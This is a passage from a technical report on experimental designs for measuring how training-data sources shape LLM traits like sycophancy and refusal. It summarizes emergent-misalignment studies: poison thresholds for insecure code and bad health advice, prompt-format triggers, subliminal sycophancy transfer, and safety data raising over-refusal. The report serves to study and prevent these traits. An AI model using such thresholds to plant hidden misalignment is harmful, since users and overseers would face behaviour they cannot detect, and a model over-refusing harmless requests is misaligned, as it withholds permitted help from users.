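where *m* is the number of domains (their word for sources). The equation has only *m* + 1 coefficients. It allows for some curvature through the exponential, but it has no separate coefficient for each pair of domains.

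Chen and colleagues tested how the number of runs affected the quality of the final mixture for 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. They used models with 30 million parameters and repeated each test with three seeds. The number of runs needed grew linearly with the number of domains, *m*, and 3(*m* + 1) runs were enough to come close to the best mixture they found, which means 27 runs for eight domains and 69 for 22. Earlier methods had used anywhere from 4 runs to RegMix's 512, often without an explanation for the number.

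The best prediction method also depends on the number of runs, which partly explains why published comparisons disagree. With 24 domains, the log-linear equation was the most accurate once there were at least 75 runs, while LightGBM needed more than 118 runs to fit well.

In the same tests, fitting a separate equation to each of 52 tasks produced a better final mixture than fitting one equation to their average, which suggests fitting a separate equation to each trait too. Centering the random mixtures on the natural proportions of the data worked about as well as centering them on a mixture already thought to be good, but centering them on a poor one led to a worse final mixture. When a domain was too small for the share that the equation recommended, limiting its share while choosing the final mixture worked better than limiting it in the test runs, because the test runs then covered a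 wider range.

The rule of 3(*m* + 1) runs has a limited scope, however. The scores measured how well models predicted correct answers to questions about mathematics, code and general knowledge. Traits are often noisier, and the aim was to find a good recipe, not to measure the effect of each source. (Some methods choose each new mixture in the light of earlier results, which makes them adaptive designs.)

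### How traits respond to the dose

Published studies of traits have found dose-response curves of several shapes. Sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model seems to level off as preference pairs are added. Blank and colleagues trained the model on random samples of the pairs written by a large and a small Qwen3 model, and sycophancy rose with the number of pairs. With about 75,000 of these pairs, it reached the level caused by the full preference data of 260,000 pairs. A developer could therefore discard more than 70 percent of the full data and see no change in sycophancy, provided enough of the Qwen3 pairs remained.

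The effect of safety data can reverse as its share grows. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on mathematics problems mixed with various amounts of safety data. A small amount of one safety dataset made harmful requests much less likely to succeed, but adding more sometimes made the model less safe again. With another dataset, safety got worse as the share rose. Where safety improved, the models usually also refused more harmless requests.

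*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with each of five amounts of data meant to prevent excessive refusal, from 600 to 1,400 examples. The best balance came with 1,200 of each. But the total also varied, from 1,600 to 2,800 examples, so the effect of the ratio can't be separated from the effect of the amount of training.

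The clearest evidence about thresholds comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the fraction that was bad. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, whereas insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the examples to have this effect.

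Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with code, finance, health and legal advice, using five fractions of bad data from 10 to 90 percent and three seeds for each. In their discussion, they put the threshold at 10 to 25 percent, above which harmful answers become about ten times as common. But in their results section, they report that 10 to 25 percent had no significant effect and that moral misalignment became noticeable only above 75 percent. For their baseline with no bad data, they used the original GPT-4o rather than a model fine-tuned entirely on correct answers, so some of the damage they attribute to a small share of bad data could come from fine-tuning itself. The study is therefore weak evidence for a threshold as low as 10 percent.

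A threshold can also depend on which questions the model is asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of its training data. When the researchers told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3 percent with 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent with 90 percent. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 31.2 and 43.3 percent. An experimenter who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the insecure code was almost harmless at any of these doses.

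The average rates rose steadily with the dose, but the rates for some individual questions peaked at an intermediate dose or jumped suddenly. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three doses to check that these patterns were not noise.

Wang and colleagues found some misalignment on standard questions with 75 percent insecure code, whereas Dubiński and colleagues found almost none with 90 percent. The difference may arise because the first study replaced the insecure code with secure code and the second replaced it with conversation. If all the other training data is conversation, a model can learn to give insecure answers only when writing code. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different questions and graders, but the possibility is another reason to report what replaced a source along with the source's share.

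### Sudden jumps

Some responses to dose are much more abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and tested how many facts the models memorized. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25 percent of the data or less, and began to improve only above 30 percent. Models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, recalled almost none of the facts at a 30 percent share and about 80 percent of them at a 40 percent share. At a 20 percent share, the smaller models still recalled almost nothing after 16 times as much training.

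Gu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited capacity. Training allocates capacity to whichever data reduce the overall loss most. Below a certain share, the biographies come up so rarely that learning them reduces the loss less than learning more of the web text, so the model doesn't learn them. Larger models have spare capacity and start learning the biographies at a smaller share, so a small test model can miss an effect that a large one would show.

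There is some evidence that sycophancy, a trait, can jump in a similar way to fact memorization. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on number sequences written by a sycophantic copy of it. They used doses from 100 to 8,000 examples, mostly doubling each time. At 250 examples, sycophancy jumped to about 94 percent, and it stayed within roughly 10 points of that at higher doses. They graded answers with a program that measures how similar sentences are, which is much cruder than grading with a modern language model.

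An apparent threshold can result from testing too few prompts. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise in a straight line from −8 with no bad data to 2 with only bad data. The rate of misaligned answers is then 0.03 percent with no bad data, 0.4 percent with 25 percent bad data, 5 percent with 50 percent and 38 percent with 75 percent. With 100 prompts, the first two mixtures would usually both score zero, so the trait would seem to appear suddenly. Wang and colleagues found evidence of such hidden growth. When 5 percent of the training data was bad, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters was already more active.

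### What a threshold does to the analysis

Suppose a source has no effect on a trait below a share of 30 percent and adds 40 points above it. An experimenter who trains at shares of 0, one-half and 1, as in the optimal designs, gets scores of 0, 40 and 40. With *x* as the source's share, the second-order equation that fits these scores is

score = 40*x* + 80*x*(1 − *x*)

The curve passes exactly through all three measurements, so the experimenter has no sign that anything is wrong. But it predicts a score of 11 at a share of 10 percent and 25 at a share of 25 percent, when the true score at both shares is 0. The equation also has a large interaction of 80 between this source and the data that replaced it, although the replacement data had no influence.

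A two-level design can miss the threshold or exaggerate its importance. In the original 16-run design for eight equal sources, with the sources that are on rescaled to fill the total, every trainable run contains four or eight sources. No share exceeds 25 percent, so the source under study seems to have no effect. Reversing the settings of one of the other sources to avoid the empty run, as suggested earlier, gives a design that is equally good for on/off sources, but some of its runs contain only three sources. The source under study then makes up a third of the data in three of the eight runs that include it. Its estimated main effect is 3/8 × 40 = 15 points, even though it has no effect at its 12.5 percent share of the full recipe.

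### Placing the levels

To find a threshold, the experimenter needs to train models with several different shares of one source, keeping the other sources in fixed proportions to one another. If the threshold could be anywhere, it is efficient to double the share at each step, for example by testing 0, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. If the trait jumps between two neighboring nonzero shares, the experimenter then knows the threshold to within a factor of two. One of the tested shares should be the one the developer plans to use.

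Evenly spaced doses are better once researchers know roughly where the rise begins. Gu and colleagues used steps of 5 percentage points for their smaller models, which located the start of the rise fairly precisely. They used steps of 10 points for the larger models, so the jump could be anywhere between 30 and 40 percent.

The experimenter should also use a graded score and include some prompts that resemble the suspect data. A step or an S-shaped curve will usually fit the results better than a quadratic. Decision trees can also represent a jump, but they need more runs.

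Seven doses with two seeds each take 14 runs, or about $258,000 at Olmo 3's price. Testing all 22 sources this way would cost $5.7 million, so it makes sense only for one or two sources that a screening experiment or other evidence has already singled out. A two-level screen can miss a source whose effect appears only above a threshold dose, so a source that looks suspicious for other reasons is worth testing at a higher dose even if the screen found no effect.

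## Adaptive designs

An *adaptive design* uses early results to choose later runs. An experimenter who screens 22 sources and then tests several doses of the worst one is already using such a design. Most sources probably have no effect on a given trait, but a design fixed in advance keeps varying them until the last run. An adaptive design drops sources once they appear to have no effect and uses the remaining runs to test the others.

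### Splitting 64 sources in half

*Sequential bifurcation* does this by repeated halving. Suppose a developer has 64 small sources, and sources 11, 38 and 52 each add 8 points to a base sycophancy score of 20. Neutral text replaces any source that is switched off, and we ignore noise for now.

The experimenter first trains one model with no sources and one with all 64, which score 20 and 44. A third model, trained on sources 1 to 32, scores 28. The first half therefore adds 28 − 20 = 8 points and the second half adds 44 − 28 = 16, so both halves contain sources that raise the score. The next two runs split each half in two. A model trained on sources 1 to 16 alone also scores 28, so those sources account for all 8 points and the experimenter can discard sources 17 to 32. Each split takes one new run, because training on every source up to the new boundary gives a score from which the experimenter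 can calculate the contributions of the groups on both sides.

| Round | New runs | Sources still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 1 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |

The search takes 17 runs, whereas training once on the full mixture and once without each of the 64 sources takes 65. If the three active sources were numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the list, the search would take only nine. Placing sources that are likely to be active next to each other can therefore reduce the number of runs, and Woods and Lewis suggest ordering the list by suspected importance.

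### Counting again with noise

With the usual 4 points of noise per run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. An experimenter who keeps any group that seems to add more than 4 points will wrongly keep a harmless group 24 percent of the time and wrongly discard a group with one active source just as often. The search involves 29 comparisons this close. Training 18 seeds of each version cuts the error rate to 0.13 percent per comparison and gives at least a 96 percent chance that all 29 are correct, but it raises the number of runs from 17 to 306.

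A Plackett–Burman design for 64 sources takes 68 runs. If the sources don't interact, the estimated main effects have a standard error of just under 1 point, and the same 4-point threshold sorts all 64 sources correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Noise thus reverses the ranking of the two methods, because each comparison in sequential bifurcation uses only two versions of the data.

The method comes from computer simulation, where a run may have no noise. In *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003) applied it to a noisy simulation of an Ericsson supply chain with 92 factors. They tested 21 combinations of factor settings five times each and found 11 important factors. This took 105 runs, slightly more than the 96 a Plackett–Burman design would have needed.

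The experimenter can save some repeats by not fixing their number in advance. *Factor Screening for Simulation with Multiple Responses* (Shi, Kleijnen and Liu, 2012) uses a sequential probability ratio test, in which the experimenter checks the accumulated evidence after each repeat and stops once it is strong enough to decide whether the group matters. Clear cases therefore need fewer repeats. But even if this halved the 306 runs, the search would still need more than twice as many runs as the fixed design.

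*Group screening* is less sensitive to noise. The experimenter divides the 64 sources into eight groups of eight, treats each group as a single source, and trains the models in the 16-run resolution IV design. Each estimated group effect then has a standard error of 2 points. Keeping every group with an estimated effect above 3 points misses an active group only 0.6 percent of the time, though it occasionally keeps an inactive one. Here the three active sources are in three different groups, which leaves 24 sources for a second, 36-run Plackett–Burman design. The whole experiment takes 52 runs in two rounds and identifies exactly the right sources about 95 percent of the time. The saving over 68 runs is modest, about $294,000 at $18,400 a run.

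### Sources that cancel or work only together

All these calculations assume that active sources push the trait in the same direction. Suppose B raised sycophancy by 8 points and D lowered it by 8, and both were in a group with six sources that had no effect. The group's total effect would be zero, and the experimenter would discard both.

Kleijnen and colleagues found that the direction of a factor's effect is easy to guess in practice. For example, faster transport lowers the cost of a supply chain. They advise testing any factor of uncertain direction individually, which for sycophancy could mean testing most of the sources individually. Another remedy is to repeat the group screening with new random groups. With eight groups of eight, B and D have a one-in-nine chance of being in the same group each time. Woods and Lewis describe a version that also swaps the meaning of "on" and "off"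 for randomly chosen factors. If D is turned off when B is turned on, their effects add instead of canceling.

Sources that work only together cause a different error. In the original worked example, B and D add 8 points of sycophancy if both are on. Taking the eight sources in alphabetical order, sequential bifurcation trains these six versions:

| Sources on | True sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
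| A | 28 |
| A, B | 28 |
| A, B, C | 28 |
| A, B, C, D | 36 |
| All eight | 36 |

The experimenter would conclude that A and D add 8 points each and that B does nothing. B seems to have no effect only because D was still off when B was switched on. If they were switched on in reverse alphabetical order, the experimenter would attribute D's 8 points to B instead.

Mirror-image runs correct this, as they do in a fold-over. B's estimated effect is then the average of 0, its effect with only the earlier sources on, and 8, its effect with only the later ones on. That average is 4, which is B's main effect, and D's estimate is also 4. Shi and colleagues point out that mirroring doubles the number of runs. When results are noisy, though, the total need not rise, because the mirrored runs also serve as repeats. In the search through 64 sources, 32 versions with mirroring and nine seeds each are about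 as precise as 17 versions without it and 18 seeds each. The experimenter needs a threshold below 4 points to keep B and D.

### A few more runs to settle an ambiguity

Two-stage designs are also useful with only eight sources. The 16-run design for the worked example gave correct main effects, but it showed only that one of four interactions (AH, BD, CE or FG) affects sycophancy. Heredity favored BD. To check, the experimenter needs new versions in which BD has the opposite sign to the other three:

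| Run | Sources on | True sycophancy | True refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A, B, C, D, F | 36 | 25 |
| 18 | E, G, H | 20 | 25 |
| 19 | A, B, H | 28 | 5 |
| 20 | C, D, E, F, G | 20 | 25 |

Runs 17 and 18 are mirror images, as are runs 19 and 20, so averaging each pair removes the main effects. Average sycophancy is 28 for the first pair and 24 for the second. If AH, CE or FG were responsible instead of BD, the second pair would be 4 points higher.

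The difference between the pairs has a standard deviation of 4 points, so with four runs, noise would lead to the wrong explanation 16 percent of the time. Three seeds of each version, or 12 runs, would reduce that to 4 percent. For refusal, the same four runs separate FG from BD with an error rate below 1 percent, because the interaction is two and a half times as large. It therefore makes sense to measure the size of the ambiguous effect before deciding on repeats.

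### Discarding sources round by round

Han and colleagues extend the idea to supersaturated designs, which have fewer runs than sources. After each round, they fit a LASSO to all the runs so far, adjusting for any shift between rounds. They then rank the factors by coefficient size, discard those with the smallest coefficients, and add those above the largest gap in the ranking to their final list. Factors on the list stay at one setting from then on, and the next round varies only the undecided ones.

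In one simulated experiment with 80 factors, five of them active, the first round used 40 runs, discarded 64 factors and identified two of the active ones. Two more rounds, of seven and two runs, identified the other three and discarded the rest, for a total of 49 runs.

Over many simulations with strong effects, the sequential method wrongly selected between one and two of the 75 inactive factors, compared with about 15 for a single LASSO on the same number of runs. But it missed 14 percent of the active factors, while the LASSO missed 3 percent. With weaker effects, from one to four times the noise, it missed 43 percent and the LASSO missed 25 percent. A's effect on sycophancy is in this weaker range, at twice the noise. The sequential method saves runs after the screening, because a shorter list needs fewer follow-up runs. When Han and colleagues gave both methods the same total budget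 and limited the LASSO to lists short enough to follow up within it, the sequential method was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

The researchers also tested a standard formula for groundwater flow, hiding its eight inputs among 72 dummy inputs. The sequential method found each of the four strongest inputs at least 90 percent of the time. It found the fifth strongest only 43 percent of the time, compared with more than 70 percent for the single LASSO. The sequential method may not retest an input that looks weak in the first round.

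The method also depends on main effects. In a test where most of the influence came from interactions and curvature, the LASSO version stopped too early, and four other ways of ranking the factors missed 52 to 72 percent of the active ones.

### Choosing one run at a time

In the extreme case, the experimenter chooses each run based on the results of all previous runs. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated experiments to train a neural network to make these choices, selecting runs that reveal which factors are active. After the real runs, a separate calculation gives the probability that each factor is active.

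They also show that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, adaptation helps only in finding the active factors, and mainly when there are fewer runs than effects to consider. Once those factors are known, the precision of their estimated effects depends on which combinations the experimenter ran, not on the scores, so the experimenter can choose in advance the best runs for measuring those effects.

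The tests used simulated data modeled on three published laboratory experiments. With 26 factors and 16 runs, 30 percent of the factors the adaptive method selected were false findings, compared with 38 percent for the best fixed design. With 15 factors and ten or more runs, the two did equally well. For interactions, the adaptive method had a clear advantage only with six factors and about 14 runs. Its 95 percent intervals for active interactions contained the true value only about 75 percent of the time.

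By this standard, adaptation helps little when an experimenter wants the main effects of 22 sources and can do 24 runs. It becomes attractive with 60 sources, or with eight sources if the experimenter also wants their 28 two-way interactions.

### Finding the best mixture is a different problem

Developers more often use adaptive methods to improve a mixture than to explain a trait. *Bayesian optimization* starts from a few trained mixtures and fits a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that predicts the score of any other mixture and the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule then selects the mixture with the highest expected improvement,

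E[max(0, *y* − *y*\*)]

where *y* is the new mixture's unknown score and *y*\* is the best score so far. A mixture can rank highly because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is very uncertain.

*ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) also lets the algorithm choose the model size, which makes the method *multi-fidelity*. The algorithm picks the run that it estimates will give the most information about the best achievable score per unit of compute. It starts almost entirely with small models and moves to larger ones when more small runs would add little information.

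To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of the 17 datasets in Tülu 3, an open fine-tuning collection, with 200,000 examples per run. They trained on 256 mixtures at 0.5 billion parameters, 128 at 3 billion and 76 at 7 billion. These 460 runs took 13,119 GPU-hours, or about $26,000 at $2 an hour. The multi-fidelity search found the best mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model 2.2 times as fast as Bayesian optimization with a single model size, and 4.4 times as fast as the older methods.

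The searches looked up results in this table instead of training new models, so "best" means the best of the 76 mixtures already trained. Each mixture was trained only once per size, and average scores at 7 billion parameters differed by only about 3 points, so part of the top mixture's lead may be due to its random seed. The mixture with the best average was near the bottom on HumanEval, the set of programming problems.

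An optimizer is poorly suited to finding causes because it avoids the mixtures that attribution requires. In the worked example, an optimizer minimizing sycophancy might learn early to keep B off. D has no effect without B, so it would look harmless in every later run, even though it adds 8 points in the developer's full recipe.

The 460 runs are more useful for attribution than the search, because Chen, Ouyang and colleagues drew the mixtures at random around Tülu 3's original proportions. They describe the trained models as public, so a researcher could score them for sycophancy or refusal without training new ones. The 256 small models are enough to fit a second-order Scheffé model, which has 153 coefficients for 17 sources.

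### The price of working in rounds

Choosing runs in rounds can make an experiment take longer. A fine-tuning run of Olmo 3's large Think model takes 36 hours on 256 GPUs, so 16 runs chosen one at a time take 24 days. A fixed design could do all 16 runs at once and finish in 36 hours, but it would need 4,096 GPUs. A developer with 256 GPUs has to train the models one after another anyway, and loses no time by looking at the results in between.

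A design that adapts to one trait may also be useless for another. The six-run search above always switches sources E to H together, so it shows that this group raises refusal by 20 points but not which of its members does so. Shi and colleagues address this by scoring every output in every run and keeping a group if it affects any output. Every factor in a group must push a given output in the same direction, so the experimenter has to guess the directions for each trait.

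The simplest protection is to randomize some runs in each round, perhaps a quarter, using a coin flip to include or exclude each source, even those already discarded. The experimenter can also use these runs to study other traits, and they cover combinations that the adaptive rule no longer tries. At the end, the experimenter can also compare models trained with and without all the discarded sources. If the score changes, the search missed an effect, but an unchanged score doesn't rule one out, because two missed sources could cancel each other.

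Selecting the largest effects also exaggerates them. If none of 22 sources had any effect, the highest estimate from a 24-run Plackett–Burman design would still average about 3 points. To avoid this, the final estimate should come only from new models trained with new seeds, since adding the screening runs would bring back some of the exaggeration. As calculated earlier, confirming an 8-point effect takes about 12 runs, which should use the developer's real training recipe.

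The experimenter should decide before the first run when to stop. Someone who tests a source that has no effect after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first result beyond 1.96 standard errors, has a 14 percent chance of a false positive, compared with 5 percent for a single test. A sequential probability ratio test accounts for repeated looks at the data. A fixed number of rounds, followed by a confirmation of fixed size, is simpler and makes the budget predictable.

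## Making each run cheaper

The compute an experiment needs is the number of runs times the compute per run, and the designs so far have mostly reduced the number of runs. An experimenter can reduce the compute per run by training a smaller model, using less data, updating only part of the model, or starting from a partly trained one. Scores that require no retraining can also replace some of the retraining. Any of these shortcuts can change the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

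### Smaller models and shorter runs

Training data usually affect the prediction error of small and large models in similar ways. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and measured their loss on six tests. Across the ten datasets, the losses of 57-million-parameter models closely tracked those of 760-million-parameter models, which needed 175 times as much compute. The losses of 40-million-parameter models tracked those of the large models poorly on two of the six tests.

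Even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing, their loss still showed which data had helped. Experiments with small models therefore need a graded score, such as loss, rather than a count of correct answers. But the ten datasets differed from one another far more than two versions of a fine-tuning mixture usually do, so these correlations may be weaker for similar mixtures.

Behavior carries over from small models to large ones less regularly than loss does. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on data known to cause emergent misalignment. Bad medical advice made about 24 percent of answers misaligned in a 7-billion-parameter model and 22 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. Under one training method, insecure code had a clear effect on the 32-billion-parameter model, but the misalignment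 rate stayed at or below about 2 percent in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. An experimenter who tested only the smallest model would have missed the effect of insecure code.

Shortening the training run causes a different problem if a source is small enough to need repeating. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) mixed web text with WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles of only 117 million tokens. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15 percent WikiText, which meant about five passes through the collection. In a run one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture was 100 percent WikiText, 85 percentage points too high, because even that meant only two passes.

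The remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. If a source has *n* tokens and makes up a share *h* of a run of *T* tokens, the model trains on it *Th*/*n* times. Dividing both *T* and *n* by 16 leaves this number unchanged. With this correction, the short run came within 10 points of the best share. The correction backfired for a 30-million-parameter model, which learned best from about 24 repetitions, because one-sixteenth of WikiText contained too little distinct text.

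In the worked example, the experimenter could draw 5,000 of each source's 50,000 examples and keep the number of passes the same. At Olmo 3's price, a run would then cost about $1,840 instead of $18,400. Whether a trait still appears depends on how many examples it takes to teach it. Vir and Bhatnagar's GPT-2 became sycophantic after 250 examples, so a one-tenth sample of a large source would probably still produce that effect. Olmo 3 needed about 75,000 preference pairs to reach its full level of sycophancy, so a one-tenth sample would probably understate that effect.

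### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. Drake and Eberstadt needed eight H100 GPUs to fine-tune all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model, but only one smaller GPU to train adapters for it.

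The two methods disagreed about insecure code. With rank-32 adapters, 3.4 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning on the same data. Both results held up across four seeds. In a series of runs with different ranks, the rate fell as the rank rose:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

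Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already has. Bad medical advice caused misalignment with both adapters and full fine-tuning. Screening with adapters would therefore correctly link the medical advice to misalignment, but would also link insecure code to it, even though full fine-tuning on that code hardly produces the trait.

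Adapters sometimes give the same results as full fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues used adapters in their cross-tuning experiment and found the same pattern of biases in fully fine-tuned models. If the developer will fine-tune all the weights, the experimenter should repeat at least the most important comparison that way. If the developer will use adapters, the experimenter should use adapters of the same rank.

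### Starting from a checkpoint

An experimenter who restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, only has to run the training that follows. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) trained a 152-million-parameter model on web text and four kinds of synthetic arithmetic. They tested it on 200 problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never occurred in training. From a checkpoint that solved 17 of these problems, they trained three continuations without each source and three with random data removed.

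| Data removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random data | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |

Each continuation used about 3 percent as many tokens as the original run, so all 18 together took little more than half the compute of one full training run. Three of the 18 left out web text. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which may explain part of their large effect.

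A restart measures the effect of removing a source *from that point on*, in a model that may already have learned from it. The result also depends on the earlier data. In a smaller model, the same 800 steps of arithmetic training led to 130 correct answers after pretraining on code, but only 26 after pretraining on web text. The results might not hold for another pretraining seed either.

Several runs can also share their early training. If 60 percent of the mixture is the same in every version, an experimenter can train on that part once and then branch into a separate run for each version. Sixteen versions then cost as much as 0.6 + 16 × 0.4 = 7 full runs, or $129,000 instead of $294,000. However, this puts the data under study last. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found stronger traces of data that entered training late, so the branches may overstate the effects that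 the same sources would have in a shuffled mixture.

Bordt and Pawelczyk put the data for ten unrelated experiments into a single pretraining run, changing 1.8 percent of its tokens, and reproduced the results of five earlier studies. This works only if each experiment affects only its own outcome. To check, they briefly trained a checkpoint on the data of one experiment at a time, measured all the outcomes, and found no effects on the other experiments. But when they applied the same check to benchmarks, training on the answers to one science test raised the score on another by 6.2 points. Eight sources that may all cause sycophancy can't share a run in this way, because they would all change the same score.

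### Averaging weights instead of mixing data

With weight averaging, the experimenter trains one model per source, all from the same starting weights θ₀. To imitate a mixture with shares α₁, α₂ and so on, the experimenter calculates

θ = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Eight sources need eight trainings, after which every further mixture costs only the time to score it.

*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) compared the perplexity of averaged models with that of models trained on the combined data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. On text from outside the training data, the perplexities of the best averages had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with those of the models trained on the combined data. Simulating all 231 pairs of 22 academic fields took 640 GPU-hours, whereas training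 a model on every pair would have taken 2,688. All the models had first shared a long period of training, and Na and colleagues don't know how much of it the method requires.

Later tests used benchmarks instead of perplexity. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 96 mixtures of general, code and mathematics data. They then tried to predict the models' ranking, either by averaging seven component models or by training a separate model on each mixture for a shorter time. The last four columns give rank correlations between the predictions and the real results.

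| Method | Total training tokens | General | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged models | 211 billion | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Short runs | 224 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Longer runs | 1,344 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Averaging was as accurate as separate training that used six times as many tokens. The averaged models ranked the mixtures almost perfectly, but they reached only 68 percent of the real models' mathematics scores. They are therefore good enough for choosing a mixture, but not for estimating how many points of sycophancy a source adds.

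*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) reports rank correlations above 0.9 on benchmarks for larger models, but its analysis shows that averaging leaves out interactions between different sources. Let *g_j* be the gradient from source *j*, which sets the direction of the weight update, and let *H_k* be the curvature of the loss on source *k*. Training on a mixture produces second-order terms *H_k g_j* for every pair of sources, because learning from one source changes what the model then learns from another. Averaging keeps only the terms in which *j* and *k* are the same source.

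Averaging can therefore miss the interactions that matter most to the experimenter. Suppose B makes a model sycophantic only when the model also trains on D. A model trained on B or D alone would not be sycophantic, and the average of the two might not be either. None of these three papers tested a trait such as sycophancy or refusal. An unlucky seed for A's model also affects every average that includes A, so the averages share noise, and scoring 255 of them is far less informative than training 255 models.

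### Scores for grouping and choosing sources

Influence functions, probes and model judges can help the experimenter decide what counts as a source and which sources to vary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) adapts influence functions to traits by estimating a training example's effect on an internal direction that represents the trait. Ordinary influence functions instead start from a particular test answer and often favor examples that share words with it.

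Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Concept Influence reduced "evil" and sycophantic behavior more effectively than ordinary influence functions did, but it was no faster:

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
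|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The vector filter is a simple probe that measures how strongly an example activates the trait direction. The projection difference subtracts from this measurement the activation produced by the model's own answer to the same prompt. Scoring 400,000 examples would take about 6 hours with the vector filter and 130 hours with Concept Influence, and the gradient methods would also need a compute-heavy preparatory calculation. The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

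In the same work, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by content, using a sparse autoencoder. This splits a model's activations into features, many with a recognizable meaning, such as conspiracy theories or criminality. Removing the groups that scored highest on Concept Influence weakened the "evil" trait more than removing those that scored highest on ordinary influence. An experimenter could use such groups as the sources in a factorial design, after assigning each example to only one group.

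Scores for whole groups also seem more reproducible than scores for single examples. Lee and colleagues used *unrolled differentiation*, which traces an example's effect through every later update of the weights. When they changed the seed, the ranking of individual blocks of text changed almost completely, but worked examples and single facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Adding up the scores would have hidden this pattern, because each source's average score was close to zero. Yet removing the worked examples stopped the model from learning the skill. A source with widely spread scores may therefore be worth including in the experiment even if its total is small.

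Deleting the highest-scoring documents can also have little effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which removing the top 10 percent of documents reduced a model's toxicity by at most 10 percent. The document scores reflected common function words and stray tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. Suppressing selected tokens instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, and tokens selected with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters.

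### How accurate are the scores?

Accuracy depends heavily on how much training a score has to cover. Over windows of 100 training steps, Lee and colleagues' scores had an LDS (the rank correlation with real retraining) of 0.86 to 0.99. Over a full run of a smaller model, the calculation overflowed, and a stabilized version had an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22, which was not clearly better than chance. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an approximation that needs less compute and only six checkpoints. Unlike ordinary influence functions, it can distinguish the stages of training, so it is better suited to assistants.

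Redundant data also cause trouble here. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so the documents responsible for each answer were known. A gradient method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10 percent when each fact appeared in 50.

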